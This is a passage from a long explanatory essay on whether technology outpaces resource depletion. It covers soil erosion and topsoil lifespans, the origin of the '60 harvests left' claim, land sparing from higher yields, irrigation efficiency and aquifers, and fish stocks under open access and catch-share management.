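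The weakest assumption is that one fixed number describes how well clean inputs replace dirty ones. Solar power is a good substitute for coal at noon in summer but a poor one during a still week in winter. As solar's share grows, more of the remaining demand comes from hours and uses, such as long flights, for which it is a poor substitute. Research on batteries, grids and clean fuels could keep substitution easy, but each of those technologies may need its own initial support before the market can develop it unaided.

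## Can better farming outrun soil erosion?

Farmers have no substitute for soil on the scale of the world's grain harvest, whereas solar panels can replace a coal power station. Farmers can slow erosion or raise yields faster than erosion lowers them. So far they have mostly raised yields, but better seeds and fertiliser can keep doing this only while enough soil remains.

### How soil forms and why ploughing removes it

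Soil forms as water, roots and microbes break down the rock or sediment beneath it and dead plants add organic matter. Scientists can measure the rate with beryllium-10, an isotope that cosmic rays create in minerals near the ground surface. The more slowly rock turns to soil, the longer it stays near the surface and the more beryllium-10 it collects. In *Arable soil formation*, Evans used this method on two English hillslopes, one farmed and one wooded, and measured soil formation at 0.026 to 0.096 mm a year. *Agricultural practices can threaten soil resilience through changing feedback loops* gives a typical figure of about 0.025 mm a year, close to the bottom of that range.

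Plants break the fall of raindrops, and their roots hold soil in place. A ploughed field is bare for part of the year, so rain can loosen the surface and wash it away. Ploughing also speeds the decay of the organic matter that binds soil into crumbs, and it can leave a compacted layer that stops rain from soaking in. According to Scientific American, each pass of the plough also pushes some soil downhill, so the soil on hilltops gets thinner even without heavy rain.

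In 2007 the geologist David Montgomery compiled 1,673 published measurements from around the world to compare erosion with soil formation.

| What researchers measured | Median (mm a year) | Mean (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion on conventionally ploughed fields | 1.54 | 3.94 |
| Erosion under conservation farming, such as no-till or terraces | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Erosion under natural vegetation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
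| Soil formation | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Montgomery concluded that ploughed fields lose soil 10 to 100 times as fast as it forms, with a typical net loss of about 1 mm a year. Researchers tend to study fields where erosion is a known problem, so the average ploughed field may erode more slowly than his compilation suggests. Under conservation farming, erosion was only a few times faster than soil formation.

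American guidelines have allowed soil losses of about 1 mm a year since the 1950s. The Soil Conservation Service had hardly any data on soil formation then, so it set its limits by what farmers could achieve without "undue economic impact". Researchers have since measured a median erosion rate of 0.04 mm a year at 14 native prairies in the Midwest. According to UMass Amherst, whose geologists took part in this work, the official limit is on average 25 times what the soil can sustain.

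### How long topsoil lasts

A simple formula turns these rates into a lifespan:

lifespan = depth of topsoil / (yearly erosion − yearly formation)

Topsoil 30 cm deep that loses a net 1 mm a year lasts 300 years. It lasts 60 years on a steep field that loses 5 mm a year, and 3,000 years if the farmer can cut the net loss to 0.1 mm a year.

Borrelli, Robinson and colleagues (2017), in *An assessment of the global impact of 21st century land use change*, estimated erosion for most of the world's land. They divided it into cells 250 metres across and applied an equation that soil scientists developed for single fields:

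A = R × K × LS × C × P

A is the amount of soil that water moves in a year, in tonnes per hectare. R is the erosive force of the rain, K is how easily the soil comes loose, and LS combines the length and steepness of the slope. C is lower where plants cover the ground, and P is lower where farmers have built terraces or plough across the slope. A is the product of these factors, so farmers who cannot change the rain or the hill can still reduce erosion by 90% if they cut C to a tenth of its value.

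They put the total at 35.9 billion tonnes in 2012, up 2.5% since 2001, mainly because farmers had cleared new cropland. Cropland covered about 11% of the land they studied but accounted for half of the erosion, losing an average of 12.7 tonnes per hectare. A 1 mm layer of soil weighs about 13 tonnes per hectare, so this loss is also close to 1 mm a year.

The model covers only erosion by water, not by wind or ploughing. However, much of the soil it counts as eroded settles lower down the same slope. A later study, *Land use and climate change impacts on global soil erosion by water* (Borrelli, Robinson and colleagues, 2020), projects that heavier rain in a warmer climate could raise water erosion by 30–66% by 2070.

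Averages hide enormous differences between fields. Evans, Quinton and colleagues (2020) combined erosion measurements from 255 sites with data on soil formation in *Soil lifespans and how they can be extended by land use*, and calculated how long the top 30 cm of soil would last. Just under a third of the conventionally farmed soils would lose that layer in less than 200 years, and 16% in less than 100. Both rich and poor countries had soils with such short lifespans.

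Our World in Data's *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (2021) gives a median lifespan of 491 years for the conventionally farmed soils that were thinning, and reports that 7% were getting thicker. It also reports that half would last more than 1,000 years, which cannot be right if the median is 491. The measurements come from experimental plots, so these figures are not estimates for the world's fields. The calculation assumes that erosion continues at the same rate and that subsoil never turns into topsoil.

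### Where the 60 harvests came from

The claim that the world has only 60 harvests left goes back at least to December 2012. In *What if soil runs out?*, the soil scientist John Crawford (2012; not the Crawford cited earlier on copper) told an interviewer that a "rough calculation" gave about 60 years of topsoil. He didn't show the calculation. Two years later, Arsenault's *Only 60 Years of Farming Left If Soil Degradation Continues* reported a similar warning from Maria-Helena Semedo, a deputy director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

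Our World in Data also found versions of the claim with 30 and 100 harvests left. The figure of 100 seems to go back to a study of allotments in Leicester, England, but the study does not contain it. The botanist James Wong asked several soil scientists whether they had seen a credible figure for the number of harvests left, and none had. Alex Smith notes in *Will Climate Change Starve Us All?* that the BBC ran a similar claim as late as 2024.

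Neither Crawford nor Semedo explained where the number came from. One guess is a 1993 estimate that the world's arable land loses 75 billion tonnes of soil a year. Spread over 1.43 billion hectares of cropland, that is about 4 mm a year, which would remove 30 cm in roughly 75 years. But *Global phosphorus shortage will be aggravated by soil erosion* uses 17 billion tonnes for cropland, from Borrelli's model, and the same calculation then gives about 330 years.

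Even a better average erosion rate would not show when the world's topsoil will run out, because rates differ by a factor of about 100,000 between places. Some fields could lose their topsoil within decades while others gain soil. More than 90% of the conventionally farmed soils in Evans's data would last longer than 60 years. Cosmos' *topsoil needs a little more consideration* quotes Evans as saying that the 60-year claims "have not been supported with evidence". Crops can also keep growing in subsoil, though usually less well. Crawford expected degraded soil to reduce food production by 30% within 20 to 50 years, yet the world harvested a record amount of cereals in 2025.

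### What lost topsoil costs in yield

Much of the topsoil in the American Midwest is already gone. Evan Thaler, Isaac Larsen and Qian Yu estimated in *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt* (2021) that 35% of the region's cultivated land, give or take 11 percentage points, had lost its A-horizon, the dark, carbon-rich upper layer of soil.

In *Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA*, Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2020) used satellite images of 759 bare fields at 28 sites to tell dark topsoil from paler subsoil. Subsoil showed mostly on rounded hilltops, so they worked out how its exposure depended on the curvature of the ground. They then used detailed elevation maps to extend the result to 375,000 square kilometres. The accuracy of this extrapolation depends on how well the 28 sites represent the rest of the region.

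Bare hilltops suggest that ploughing did much of the damage, because running water usually does more harm further down a slope. UMass Amherst's *Corn Belt Farmland Has Lost a Third of its Carbon-Rich Soil* notes that national assessments of American soil loss do not include erosion from ploughing.

Thaler and his co-authors estimate that the missing topsoil lowers the region's yields by 6%, at a cost of $2.8 billion a year. If the whole loss falls on the 35% of land without an A-horizon, yields there are about 17% lower. Their estimate relies on work published in 1982 for the effect of severe erosion on yields, which newer seeds and fertilisers may have changed. American maize yields have been growing by about 1% a year, so five or six years of progress offset a loss caused by more than a century of farming.

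In 2004 Martha Bakker and colleagues reviewed experiments on how erosion affects crop yields. For each 10 cm of soil lost, yields fell by an average of about 4% in studies that compared plots with different amounts of past erosion, 11% in studies that compared points along a slope, and 27% in studies where researchers scraped the soil off by machine. Scraping probably exaggerates the harm, because it removes at once what erosion would take decades to remove.

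A field that loses a net 1 mm of soil a year takes a century to lose 10 cm. If better seeds and methods raise yields by 1% a year, yields reach 2.7 times their starting level over that century. An erosion penalty of 11% lowers this to 2.4 times, and even the 27% penalty leaves yields twice as high as at the start. Harvest figures alone would show steady growth and no sign of the lost soil. Borrelli and colleagues write that a 13% rise in production rates for common crops between 2001 and 2012 "might have masked" such damage.

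Technology has stayed well ahead of average soil losses on deep soil, but it does much worse on steep fields. A field that loses 10 mm a year loses 10 cm in a decade, and an 11% yield penalty for that loss cancels the decade's gain in yield. The penalty also tends to grow as the soil thins. Losing the first 10 cm of a deep prairie soil may reduce yields only a little, while losing the last 10 cm above bedrock leaves nothing to farm. *Future roots for future soils* explains that even where there is subsoil, it is often denser than topsoil and holds water and nutrients less well.

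Eroded soil that settles downhill does not necessarily make up for the yield lost upslope. In a small catchment in northeast China, *Soil erosion and corn yield in a cultivated catchment* found lower maize yields where erosion was faster, but no significant gain where the soil collected. FAO's *1.7 billion people experience lower crop yields due to land degradation* indicates how many people such losses may affect, though its figure also includes other land damage, such as salty soil.

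### Saving soil and replacing it

The optimists' best reply is that farmers already know how to stop most erosion. In no-till farming, they drill seed into unploughed ground among the remains of the last crop. Kwang, Thaler and Larsen (2023), in *The future of soils in the Midwestern United States*, predict that soil erosion would be 95% lower after a century if every farmer in the region adopted low-intensity tillage.

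In Evans's data, none of the plots with cover crops, which farmers grow between harvests to protect the ground, had a lifespan below 100 years. When farmers ploughed across a slope instead of up and down it, the share with lifespans below 100 years fell from 37% to 7%, and on terraces it was 2%. Of the soils under conservation measures, 39% would last more than 10,000 years.

These methods have drawbacks. Farmers who stop ploughing often need more herbicide, and terraces take up land. In 2015 Cameron Pittelkow and colleagues combined 610 studies and found that no-till lowered yields by 5.7% on average. In dry climates, however, it could match or beat ploughing if farmers also rotated crops and left stalks on the ground. In 2022 Jillian Deines and colleagues used satellite data to estimate that maize yields in the Corn Belt were 5.5% lower where farmers grew cover crops. A satellite survey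 of eastern South Dakota found cover crops on only 4% of maize and soya fields in 2022–23.

Such low adoption is easy to understand. Suppose a field loses 1 mm of soil a year and each 10 cm lost lowers yields by 11%. A cover crop that stopped all the erosion but reduced every harvest by 5.5% would take 50 years to prevent as much yield loss each year as it caused. A tenant on a short lease has no reason to wait that long. People downstream would benefit from cleaner water almost at once, but they don't normally pay the farmer. Subsidies could make cover crops more attractive to farmers, and so could breeding cover crops that compete less with the maize.

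Farmers can also make poor soil productive. From the 1970s, Brazilian agronomists used lime, phosphate and new crop varieties to turn the Cerrado, a vast savanna with acidic soil, into one of the world's main soya regions. This is strong evidence that knowledge can replace natural fertility. But the Cerrado's soils, though short of nutrients, were mostly deep, while a badly eroded hillside has little soil left.

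Fields also need a continuing supply of phosphate to stay fertile. The U.S. Geological Survey puts world reserves at about 74 billion tonnes of phosphate rock, enough for roughly 300 years of mining at the present rate, or about 140 years if use grows by 1% a year. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues predicted that production would peak around 2033. Soon afterwards, a reassessment of Morocco's deposits raised the estimate of world reserves about fourfold. Simon would have expected this kind of growth in reserves.

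Depletion is therefore unlikely to stop fertiliser production this century, but price and politics might restrict it. Morocco and Western Sahara hold about two-thirds of phosphate reserves, and many African farmers already cannot afford enough fertiliser. Only about a fifth of the phosphorus mined for food production reaches the food people eat. Erosion carries some of the rest into rivers, so keeping soil on the field slows depletion and reduces pollution.

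### Do higher yields spare wild land?

The plant breeder Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped start the Green Revolution, argued that higher yields save forests. He calculated that farmers using the methods of 1950 would have needed more than a billion extra hectares to grow the cereals the world harvested at the end of the century. Jevons's argument about coal suggests that higher yields instead encourage farmers to clear forest, because a hectare that yields more earns more, and land that was not worth farming before becomes profitable.

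Borlaug's calculation assumes that people would have eaten just as much at any price, the same mistake made in calculations that credit efficiency with huge energy savings. In 2013 James Stevenson and colleagues accounted for prices using a model of world trade and land use. They removed the gains from improved varieties in developing countries since 1965 and found that the world would have had 18 to 27 million more hectares of cropland in 2004, less than 3% of Borlaug's figure. About 2 million of those hectares would have been cleared from forest. Food would have become more expensive, so people would have eaten less and farmers elsewhere would have farmed their land more intensively. Stevenson's team thought the extra hunger would have mattered far more than the extra farmland.

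Thomas Rudel and colleagues examined ten major crops between 1970 and 2005 and found that cropland grew more slowly than population, but the area farmed seldom shrank as yields rose. The main exceptions were countries that imported grain or paid farmers to take land out of use. This shows that better crops alone rarely return land to nature. It does not refute Borlaug, since cropland might have grown even faster with lower yields.

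Thomas Hertel, Navin Ramankutty and Uris Baldos explained in 2014 how both sides could be right. World demand for staple food responds only weakly to price, so when yields rise everywhere, farmers need less land than they otherwise would. But a region that grows 5% of the world's soya adds only 5% to world supply by doubling its harvest, so the price falls little and its farmers can profitably clear more land. They take customers from other regions, where cropland may shrink.

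The world can still end up with more cropland if production moves to a place with low yields. A tonne of grain takes an eighth of a hectare at 8 tonnes per hectare and half a hectare at 2 tonnes. Hertel's team found that the Green Revolution in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East left the world with less cropland than it would otherwise have had. A future Green Revolution in Africa, where yields are low and much land is still uncleared, could at first increase the world's cropland and carbon emissions, particularly if Africa traded more with the rest of the world. After several decades of rising yields, it would spare land there too.

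National data support this account. In 2019 Nelson Villoria found that gains in farm productivity often expanded cropland in the country that made them but reduced it elsewhere through trade, with a net saving of land. Particular forests can still be lost despite that saving. Abandoned pasture in Europe does not replace the habitat lost when rainforest is cleared, and habitat loss is a major cause of extinction.

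Higher yields are most likely to spare land when the crop is a staple that people already have enough of, when farmers sell mainly within their own country, and when little suitable land is left to clear. Farmers are more likely to clear land when they grow export crops such as soya and palm oil on a forest frontier, or when new technology saves labour and lets one family farm a larger area.

Governments can change the outcome. Between 2004 and 2012, yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by more than 80% while Brazil's soya harvest grew. The government had created reserves and used satellites to catch illegal clearing, and large traders had agreed not to buy soya from newly cleared Amazon land. Better yields made these limits easier to enforce, because farmers could still grow more on land they had already cleared. Some clearing probably moved to the Cerrado, where the rules were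 weaker.

### Why efficient irrigation can drain an aquifer

Irrigation raises yields and can make up for thin soil, but in many dry regions farmers pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it. Governments often subsidise efficient sprinklers to slow the depletion. The economists Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin studied such a change above the High Plains aquifer in Kansas, where farmers lowered their nozzles so that less water blew away or evaporated. In 2014 they reported that pumping had increased. Because more of each litre reached the plants, farmers switched to crops that needed more water and irrigated slightly more land.

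An aquifer can lose more water even if farmers pump less. In 2018 Quentin Grafton and colleagues explained in *Science* that much of the water an inefficient irrigation system "wastes" soaks back into the ground or runs into a river, where someone else can use it. The table uses invented figures to compare an inefficient system that delivers 60% of its water to the crop with an efficient one that delivers 85%.

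| | Old system | Efficient system, same pumping | Efficient system, 20% less pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped from the aquifer | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Taken up by the crop | 60 | 85 | 68 |
| Lost to evaporation | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Soaks back into the aquifer | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Net loss from the aquifer | 70 | 90 | 72 |

In the last column, pumping falls by a fifth, yet the aquifer drains slightly faster than before. The farmer gains, because the crop takes up 13% more water and probably yields more. If the crop took up only 60 units as before, the farmer would pump about 71, and the aquifer would lose about 64 instead of 70. This saving is much smaller than the fall in pumping. Efficient equipment saves more where the surplus water would otherwise run into the sea or a salty aquifer, because nobody could have reused it.

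Grafton's team recommended that governments subsidise new equipment only after measuring where the water goes and capping how much farmers take. Farmers in Sheridan 6, a district in northwest Kansas, adopted such a cap in 2013. Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks found in 2018 that it had reduced groundwater use by 26%, mostly because farmers put less water on the same crops.

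## What better fishing technology does to fish stocks

A fish stock under open access is like the Kansas aquifer in that whatever one user leaves, another can take. But fish breed, and the number of young they add each year depends on how many fish the boats leave. Better equipment can therefore raise the catch for a few years, then permanently reduce it by leaving too few fish to breed.

### The Gordon–Schaefer model

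In the 1950s the Canadian economist Scott Gordon explained why fishermen on rich grounds so often stayed poor, and the American biologist Milner Schaefer worked out how a stock responds to fishing. Economists combine their work in one model. It starts with how fast the fish multiply:

yearly growth = r × X × (1 − X/K)

X is the stock, K is the largest stock the sea can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are few. Growth is slow when there are few parents or when the sea is nearly full. It peaks when the stock is half of K, and biologists call a catch equal to this peak growth the maximum sustainable yield.

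The catch depends on the boats as well as the fish:

catch = q × E × X

E is effort, such as the number of boats, and q is fishing power, the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. If p is the price of fish, each boat earns p × q × X, and running it costs c. Under open access, boats keep arriving while there is a profit and leave when there is a loss, so the stock settles where earnings equal costs:

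X = c / (p × q)

The formula doesn't include the species' growth rate (r) or the carrying capacity (K), so open access leaves the same number of fish in the sea whether the species breeds quickly or slowly.

Suppose the carrying capacity K is 100, the growth rate r is 0.4 and the stock has settled at 60. The stock grows by 0.4 × 60 × 0.4 = 9.6 a year, and the boats catch exactly that amount. Then sonar doubles the boats' fishing power. In the first year the same boats catch about 19, twice what the stock replaces, and the profits attract more boats. The stock shrinks until it settles at 30, where the annual catch is 8.4. If fishing power doubles again, the stock falls to 15 and the catch to 5.1.

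The table compares open access with a single owner who chooses the stock that gives the highest steady profit. That stock is halfway between K and the open-access stock. Boat numbers are relative to the open-access fleet at the start, which is set to 100.

| Fishing power | Open access: stock | Catch | Boats | Single owner: stock | Catch | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9.6 | 100 | 80 | 6.4 | 50 |
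| 2 | 30 | 8.4 | 88 | 65 | 9.1 | 44 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.1 | 53 | 57.5 | 9.8 | 27 |

Under open access, each boat ends up with the same catch as before the invention, because fishing power has doubled and the stock has halved. The owner, using the same sonar, lands more fish with fewer boats and keeps the stock above 50, the level that gives the maximum yield. If boats under open access catch fish so inefficiently that the stock stays above 50, better gear raises the lasting catch. It does harm once the stock is below that level.

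Jevons's mechanism requires customers to buy more when a service becomes cheaper, but in this example the price of fish never changes and demand does not have to grow. An efficient engine gets more work out of each tonne of coal, whereas sonar does not make each fish feed more people, so it is closer to an improvement in mining. Backfire at least gives people more heat or transport, while the fishing boats eventually catch less fish. If scarcity then raises the price of fish, more boats can afford to keep fishing and the stock falls further.

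Squires and Vestergaard (2013), in *Technical Change and The Commons*, added continuing technical progress to economists' rule for finding the most valuable stock to keep. They conclude that progress makes the problem of open access worse, and that advice which ignores it leads to too many boats. If profit is the aim, such advice also leaves too many fish in the sea, because the owner's best stock falls as fishing gets cheaper, from 80 to 57.5 in the table. *Productivity growth, catchability, stock assessments, and optimum renewable resource use* (2015) gives an example from the North Pacific albacore fishery in which the most profitable stock is smaller than the one that gives the maximum yield.

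An owner can't be relied on to conserve a fish stock. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that hunting slow-breeding animals such as whales to extinction can be the most profitable choice, if the last ones are cheap to catch and money in the bank grows faster than the population. Squires and Vestergaard, in *Putting Economics into Maximum Economic Yield*, point out that profit from fishing leaves out what the fish do for the rest of the ecosystem. When that is included, they consider it an open question whether the best stock is larger or smaller than the one that gives the maximum yield.

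### How fast fishing power grows

The University of British Columbia reports that its researchers Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated in 2019 that fishing power grows about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Their 51 case studies cover 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. Another review, *Technological development in fisheries management*, estimates 3.2% a year, which doubles fishing power every 22 years. Over a century, fishing power would grow sevenfold at the lower rate and 23-fold at the higher one.

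Ruth Thurstan and colleagues calculated in 2010 that trawlers in England and Wales were landing one-seventeenth as much fish per unit of fishing power as in 1889. In *Technological Change and the Tragedy of the Commons* (2010), Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires found that a shrinking stock had cancelled part of the technical progress in Norway's Lofoten fishery over 130 years. They thought open access was the most likely reason. But the catch per fisherman still rose, whereas in the model the whole gain disappears.

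One reason may be that wages rose too. Higher wages raise c, which by the formula leaves more fish in the sea. If running costs and fishing power both grow by 2% a year and the price of fish stays the same, the stock doesn't change. Governments often offset rising costs by subsidising fuel and new boats. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated in 2019 that governments spent about $22 billion a year on subsidies that increase fishing capacity.

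The model also assumes that fish become harder to find as they grow scarce, which eventually stops the boats. But herring swim in dense shoals even when few are left, so a crew with sonar can fill its nets until the stock has nearly gone. In the 1960s Norwegian crews began using power blocks, hydraulic winches that haul in much larger nets, and the winter herring stock collapsed within a few years. Daniel Gordon and Rögnvaldur Hannesson concluded in 2015 that the power block was the main cause.

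Growing fishing power also undermines limits on boats or days at sea. In the example, a limit of 100 boats would keep newcomers out after fishing power first doubles, but the stock would still fall to 30, at which only 88 boats could cover their costs. To keep the stock at 60, the government would have to halve the fleet.

### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

From the 1950s, European factory trawlers, which could freeze their catch on board and stay at sea for months, fished the cod grounds beyond Canada's narrow coastal waters. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 miles offshore, which ended open access to most of the grounds, and set quotas. The stock recovered for a while and then collapsed. According to Goodlede's *As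 Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*, the catch limit was still 266,000 tonnes in 1988, and the closure of the fishery in 1992 eliminated 30,000 jobs.

The quotas were too high because government scientists had overestimated the stock. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire explained in 1996 that the estimates had relied partly on the trawlers' catch per hour, which stayed high while crews improved their gear and found the remaining shoals. In the model, the catch per boat is q × X, where q is fishing power and X is the stock. If fishing power grows by 3.2% a year, the stock can shrink by 27% in ten years while the uncorrected catch per boat stays the same.

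Causes other than fishing may have contributed to the cod's collapse. The water was extremely cold around 1990, and the stock of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose sharply in 1992–94, reaching a rate that would kill about 92% of older cod in a year. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that the collapse was due to overfishing and not cold water. The department now blames both overfishing and cold water for the collapse of the wider ecosystem.

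The recovery was much slower than in the model. With r at 0.4 and no fishing, a stock at 1% of K needs less than 12 years to reach half of K. Northern cod has taken more than 30 years, although boats have caught less than 5% of the older fish each year since 2004. Capelin, which cod eat, have still not returned to their earlier numbers, and the growth formula does not account for a loss of food.

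In 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada classed the northern cod stock as healthy for the first time since the closure, with 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish. "Healthy" means above 80% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield, and the department estimates a 70% chance that the stock is above that level. It also warns that it has lowered its estimate of the stock that would give that yield, which makes the cod's condition look better than the growth in their numbers justifies. Until 2023 the department classed the stock as "critical" if it was below the average spawning stock of the 1980s, roughly 800,000 tonnes, and by that limit northern cod would still be critical.

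The government nevertheless raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes in June. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the increase. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the total harvest at 12% of the stock, or about 65,000 tonnes. The department projects that a catch of about that size gives a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than now, compared with 21% if nobody fished. The risk of the stock falling back into the critical zone by 2029 is only about 5%, so the quota is a reasonable risk, provided the estimate of the stock is right this time.

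Neighbouring cod stocks have not recovered. The northern Gulf of St Lawrence stock remains critical, and no commercial boat may target it before 2029. The stock south of Newfoundland, in the area known as 3Ps, is at its lowest on record and shows no sign of recovery, according to *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026).

### How many stocks are overfished?

The FAO counts a stock as overfished when it is too small to give its maximum sustainable yield. Such a stock need not be close to extinction. The stock of 30 in the example is overfished, but it still yields 84% of the maximum.

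Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports from the FAO's latest assessment that 37.6% of the world's marine stocks were overfished in 2023. The share was 35.5% in 2021 and about 10% in 1974. Down To Earth's *India world's number two fish producer, tops inland catches* notes that the FAO attributes some of the latest increase to a change of method, so part of that increase may not be real, but the rise since 1974 is far too large to be explained this way.

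Counts of overfished stocks treat a small local stock the same as a huge one. By weight, 72.6% of the fish landed in 2023 came from stocks that were not overfished, because governments manage large and valuable stocks, such as tuna, more carefully.

The condition of fish stocks varies more between regions than it has over time. Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial* reports that more than 85% of stocks are in good condition off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand, while more than half are overfished off northwest Africa. American and Australian crews have sonar at least as good as that of Senegalese crews, so better technology does not by itself lead to overfishing. Manuel Barange, head of the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that illegal fishing gets much of the blame but that the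 biggest problem is "insufficient management of fisheries".

### Do managed stocks recover?

The best evidence for optimism about fish comes from Ray Hilborn and colleagues, who collected scientific assessments of stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. In 2020 they found that these stocks had, on average, been growing since the 1990s and had reached the levels managers aim for. Where management was weak, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were about half as large.

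The unassessed half of the world's fish is probably in worse condition, as Hilborn's team said themselves, because countries that can afford to assess a stock can usually also afford to police it. An average can also hide depleted stocks behind abundant ones. More seriously, the assessments may be wrong. In 2024 Graham Edgar and colleagues compared estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years, and found that the original ones had tended to overstate the size of overfished stocks. Some reported recoveries had not happened. Canadian scientists also overestimated cod stocks in the 1980s. Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference in fishing pressure.

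Under a catch-share system, a government limits the total catch and gives each boat or company a fixed percentage of it, which the holder can often sell. A larger stock brings a larger quota, so holders have a reason to leave fish in the sea. In 2008, Christopher Costello and colleagues compared 121 fisheries that had adopted catch shares with more than 11,000 others, using data from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, the fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed.

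Costello's team defined a collapse as a catch below 10% of the past maximum. This is a poor guide to the number of fish, because catches also fall when a government protects a stock or customers lose interest in it. The countries that introduced catch shares, such as Iceland and New Zealand, also already managed their fisheries better than most. The team tried to correct for such differences and still found a benefit, but the comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the shares from that of the limit on the total catch. Timothy Essington found in 2010 that catch shares in North America made catches and fishing pressure steadier without clearly making stocks larger. Most of the protection for the fish may come from the limit.

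Catch shares more clearly change how fishermen use technology. When Alaska's halibut fishery had a total limit but no individual shares, crews bought bigger and faster boats to catch fish before the fleet reached the limit, and by the early 1990s the season lasted two or three days a year. After each boat received its own quota in 1995, the season grew to about eight months. Crews no longer gained by racing, so they could fish in better weather and sell fresh fish at a higher price. But shares tend to end up with a few large owners, and crews or villages without quota may lose their livelihood even as the stock recovers.

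### Has fish production really tripled?

Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that the ocean was losing one commercial species after another, and noted that the world's catch had fallen in 1969 despite better equipment. Crawford replies that production of fish and seafood has tripled since 1972. His figure is about right, but it includes fish farming.

The world produced 195 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, 103 million from farms and 92 million from wild fisheries, according to Farming News' *FAO*. Production in 1972 was about a third of that total, or 65 million tonnes. Farms supplied only a few million tonnes of it, so the wild catch must have been slightly above 60 million. The wild catch has grown by about half since then, and farms account for roughly three-quarters of the total increase. Because the population has more than doubled, the wild catch per person has fallen by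 more than a quarter.

Meadows and colleagues were still wrong to see 1969 as a turning point, because the wild catch kept growing for almost twenty years. It has been roughly level since the late 1980s, while the fishing power of a typical boat has about doubled. Pauly's team adds estimates of the fish that countries do not report, and finds that the total catch has fallen by 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996.

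On this evidence, technology has increased the supply of seafood by replacing fishing with farming, much as synthetic fertilizer replaced guano. Better fishing technology has added almost nothing to the supply for more than 30 years.

### Do farmed fish still depend on wild ones?

Farmed salmon and shrimp eat feed that contains fishmeal and fish oil, which factories make mostly from small wild fish such as anchovies. According to the Global Seafood Alliance, people eat 89% of the aquatic animals the world produces. The other 11% is about 21 million tonnes, most of which becomes meal and oil for farmed fish, pigs, poultry and pets.

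Fish farming has become less dependent on wild fish for feed. Rosamond Naylor and colleagues found in 2021 that the catch used for fishmeal and fish oil fell from 23 million tonnes in 2000 to 16 million in 2017, while production of farmed fish that need feed tripled. Feed companies had switched largely to soya and other crops. In Norway, ingredients from the sea made up about 90% of salmon feed in 1990 and about 30% in 2013. Mussels, oysters and some carp need no feed.

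Naylor's team estimated that farms used 0.28 tonnes of wild fish for each tonne they produced. Spencer Roberts and colleagues disputed this in 2024 and put the figure between 0.36 and 1.15. The upper end includes wild fish that boats kill but don't land, and much of the remaining difference comes from uncertainty about what the feed contains. Farming clearly adds to the world's supply of fish if the ratio is 0.28, but at 1.15 it would slightly reduce the supply by turning cheap fish into a smaller amount of expensive fish. The true ratio is probably well below 1.15, but it differs greatly between species, so the ratio for carp is a poor guide to the ratio for salmon.

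Replacing anchovies with soya in fish feed moves part of the demand from the sea to farmland. Fish oil is harder to replace than fishmeal because ordinary crops lack the long-chain omega-3 fats that many customers eat salmon for. Companies now make these fats from algae and genetically modified rapeseed, but at a higher cost.

Fish farming could protect wild stocks by making fish cheaper. In the formula, halving the price cancels a doubling of fishing power and brings the stock back from 30 to 60. Using national data, Stefano Longo, Richard York and colleagues reported in 2019 that aquaculture had not displaced wild catches. But catch is the wrong measure when a stock is overfished, because easing the fishing pressure can raise the catch. In the example, the catch rises from 5.1 to 8.4 as the stock recovers from 15 to 30. Comparing stocks would be a better test, but nobody has measured them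 in many of the countries where fish farming has grown fastest.

### The technology or the rule of access?

A stock of 30 and a stock of 70 can both support a catch of 8.4 a year, because the stock grows by the same amount at either level. With fishing power at 2, the stock under open access settles at 30 and the boats make no profit. If the government had set a quota of 8.4 when the stock was still at 60, the stock would have grown to 70, and costs would have taken only 43% of the boats' earnings. Technology and catch are the same in both cases, so the differences in stock and profit must come from the quota.

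However, better technology can also make the quota harder to enforce. Copeland and Taylor (2004), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, modelled countries whose governments try to manage a resource while users are tempted to cheat, and found that technical progress tends to weaken the governments' control. This may be because it makes each poached fish more profitable. In the example, if fishing power doubles again while the quota keeps the stock at 70, catching a fish costs a poacher only 21% of its sale price.

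Better technology can also help inspectors. Satellites can track boats far from shore, and cameras on deck can record what crews catch. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used satellite radar to show that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Such evidence helps only if a government acts on it, which is least likely off the coasts of poor countries and on the high seas.

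Access rules therefore seem to matter more than technology, at least for stocks that are not already badly depleted. The rules have to limit the catch itself, and the limit has to be based on estimates that account for better gear. Even strict rules may not bring back a stock that has already collapsed, as the cod in 3Ps show.

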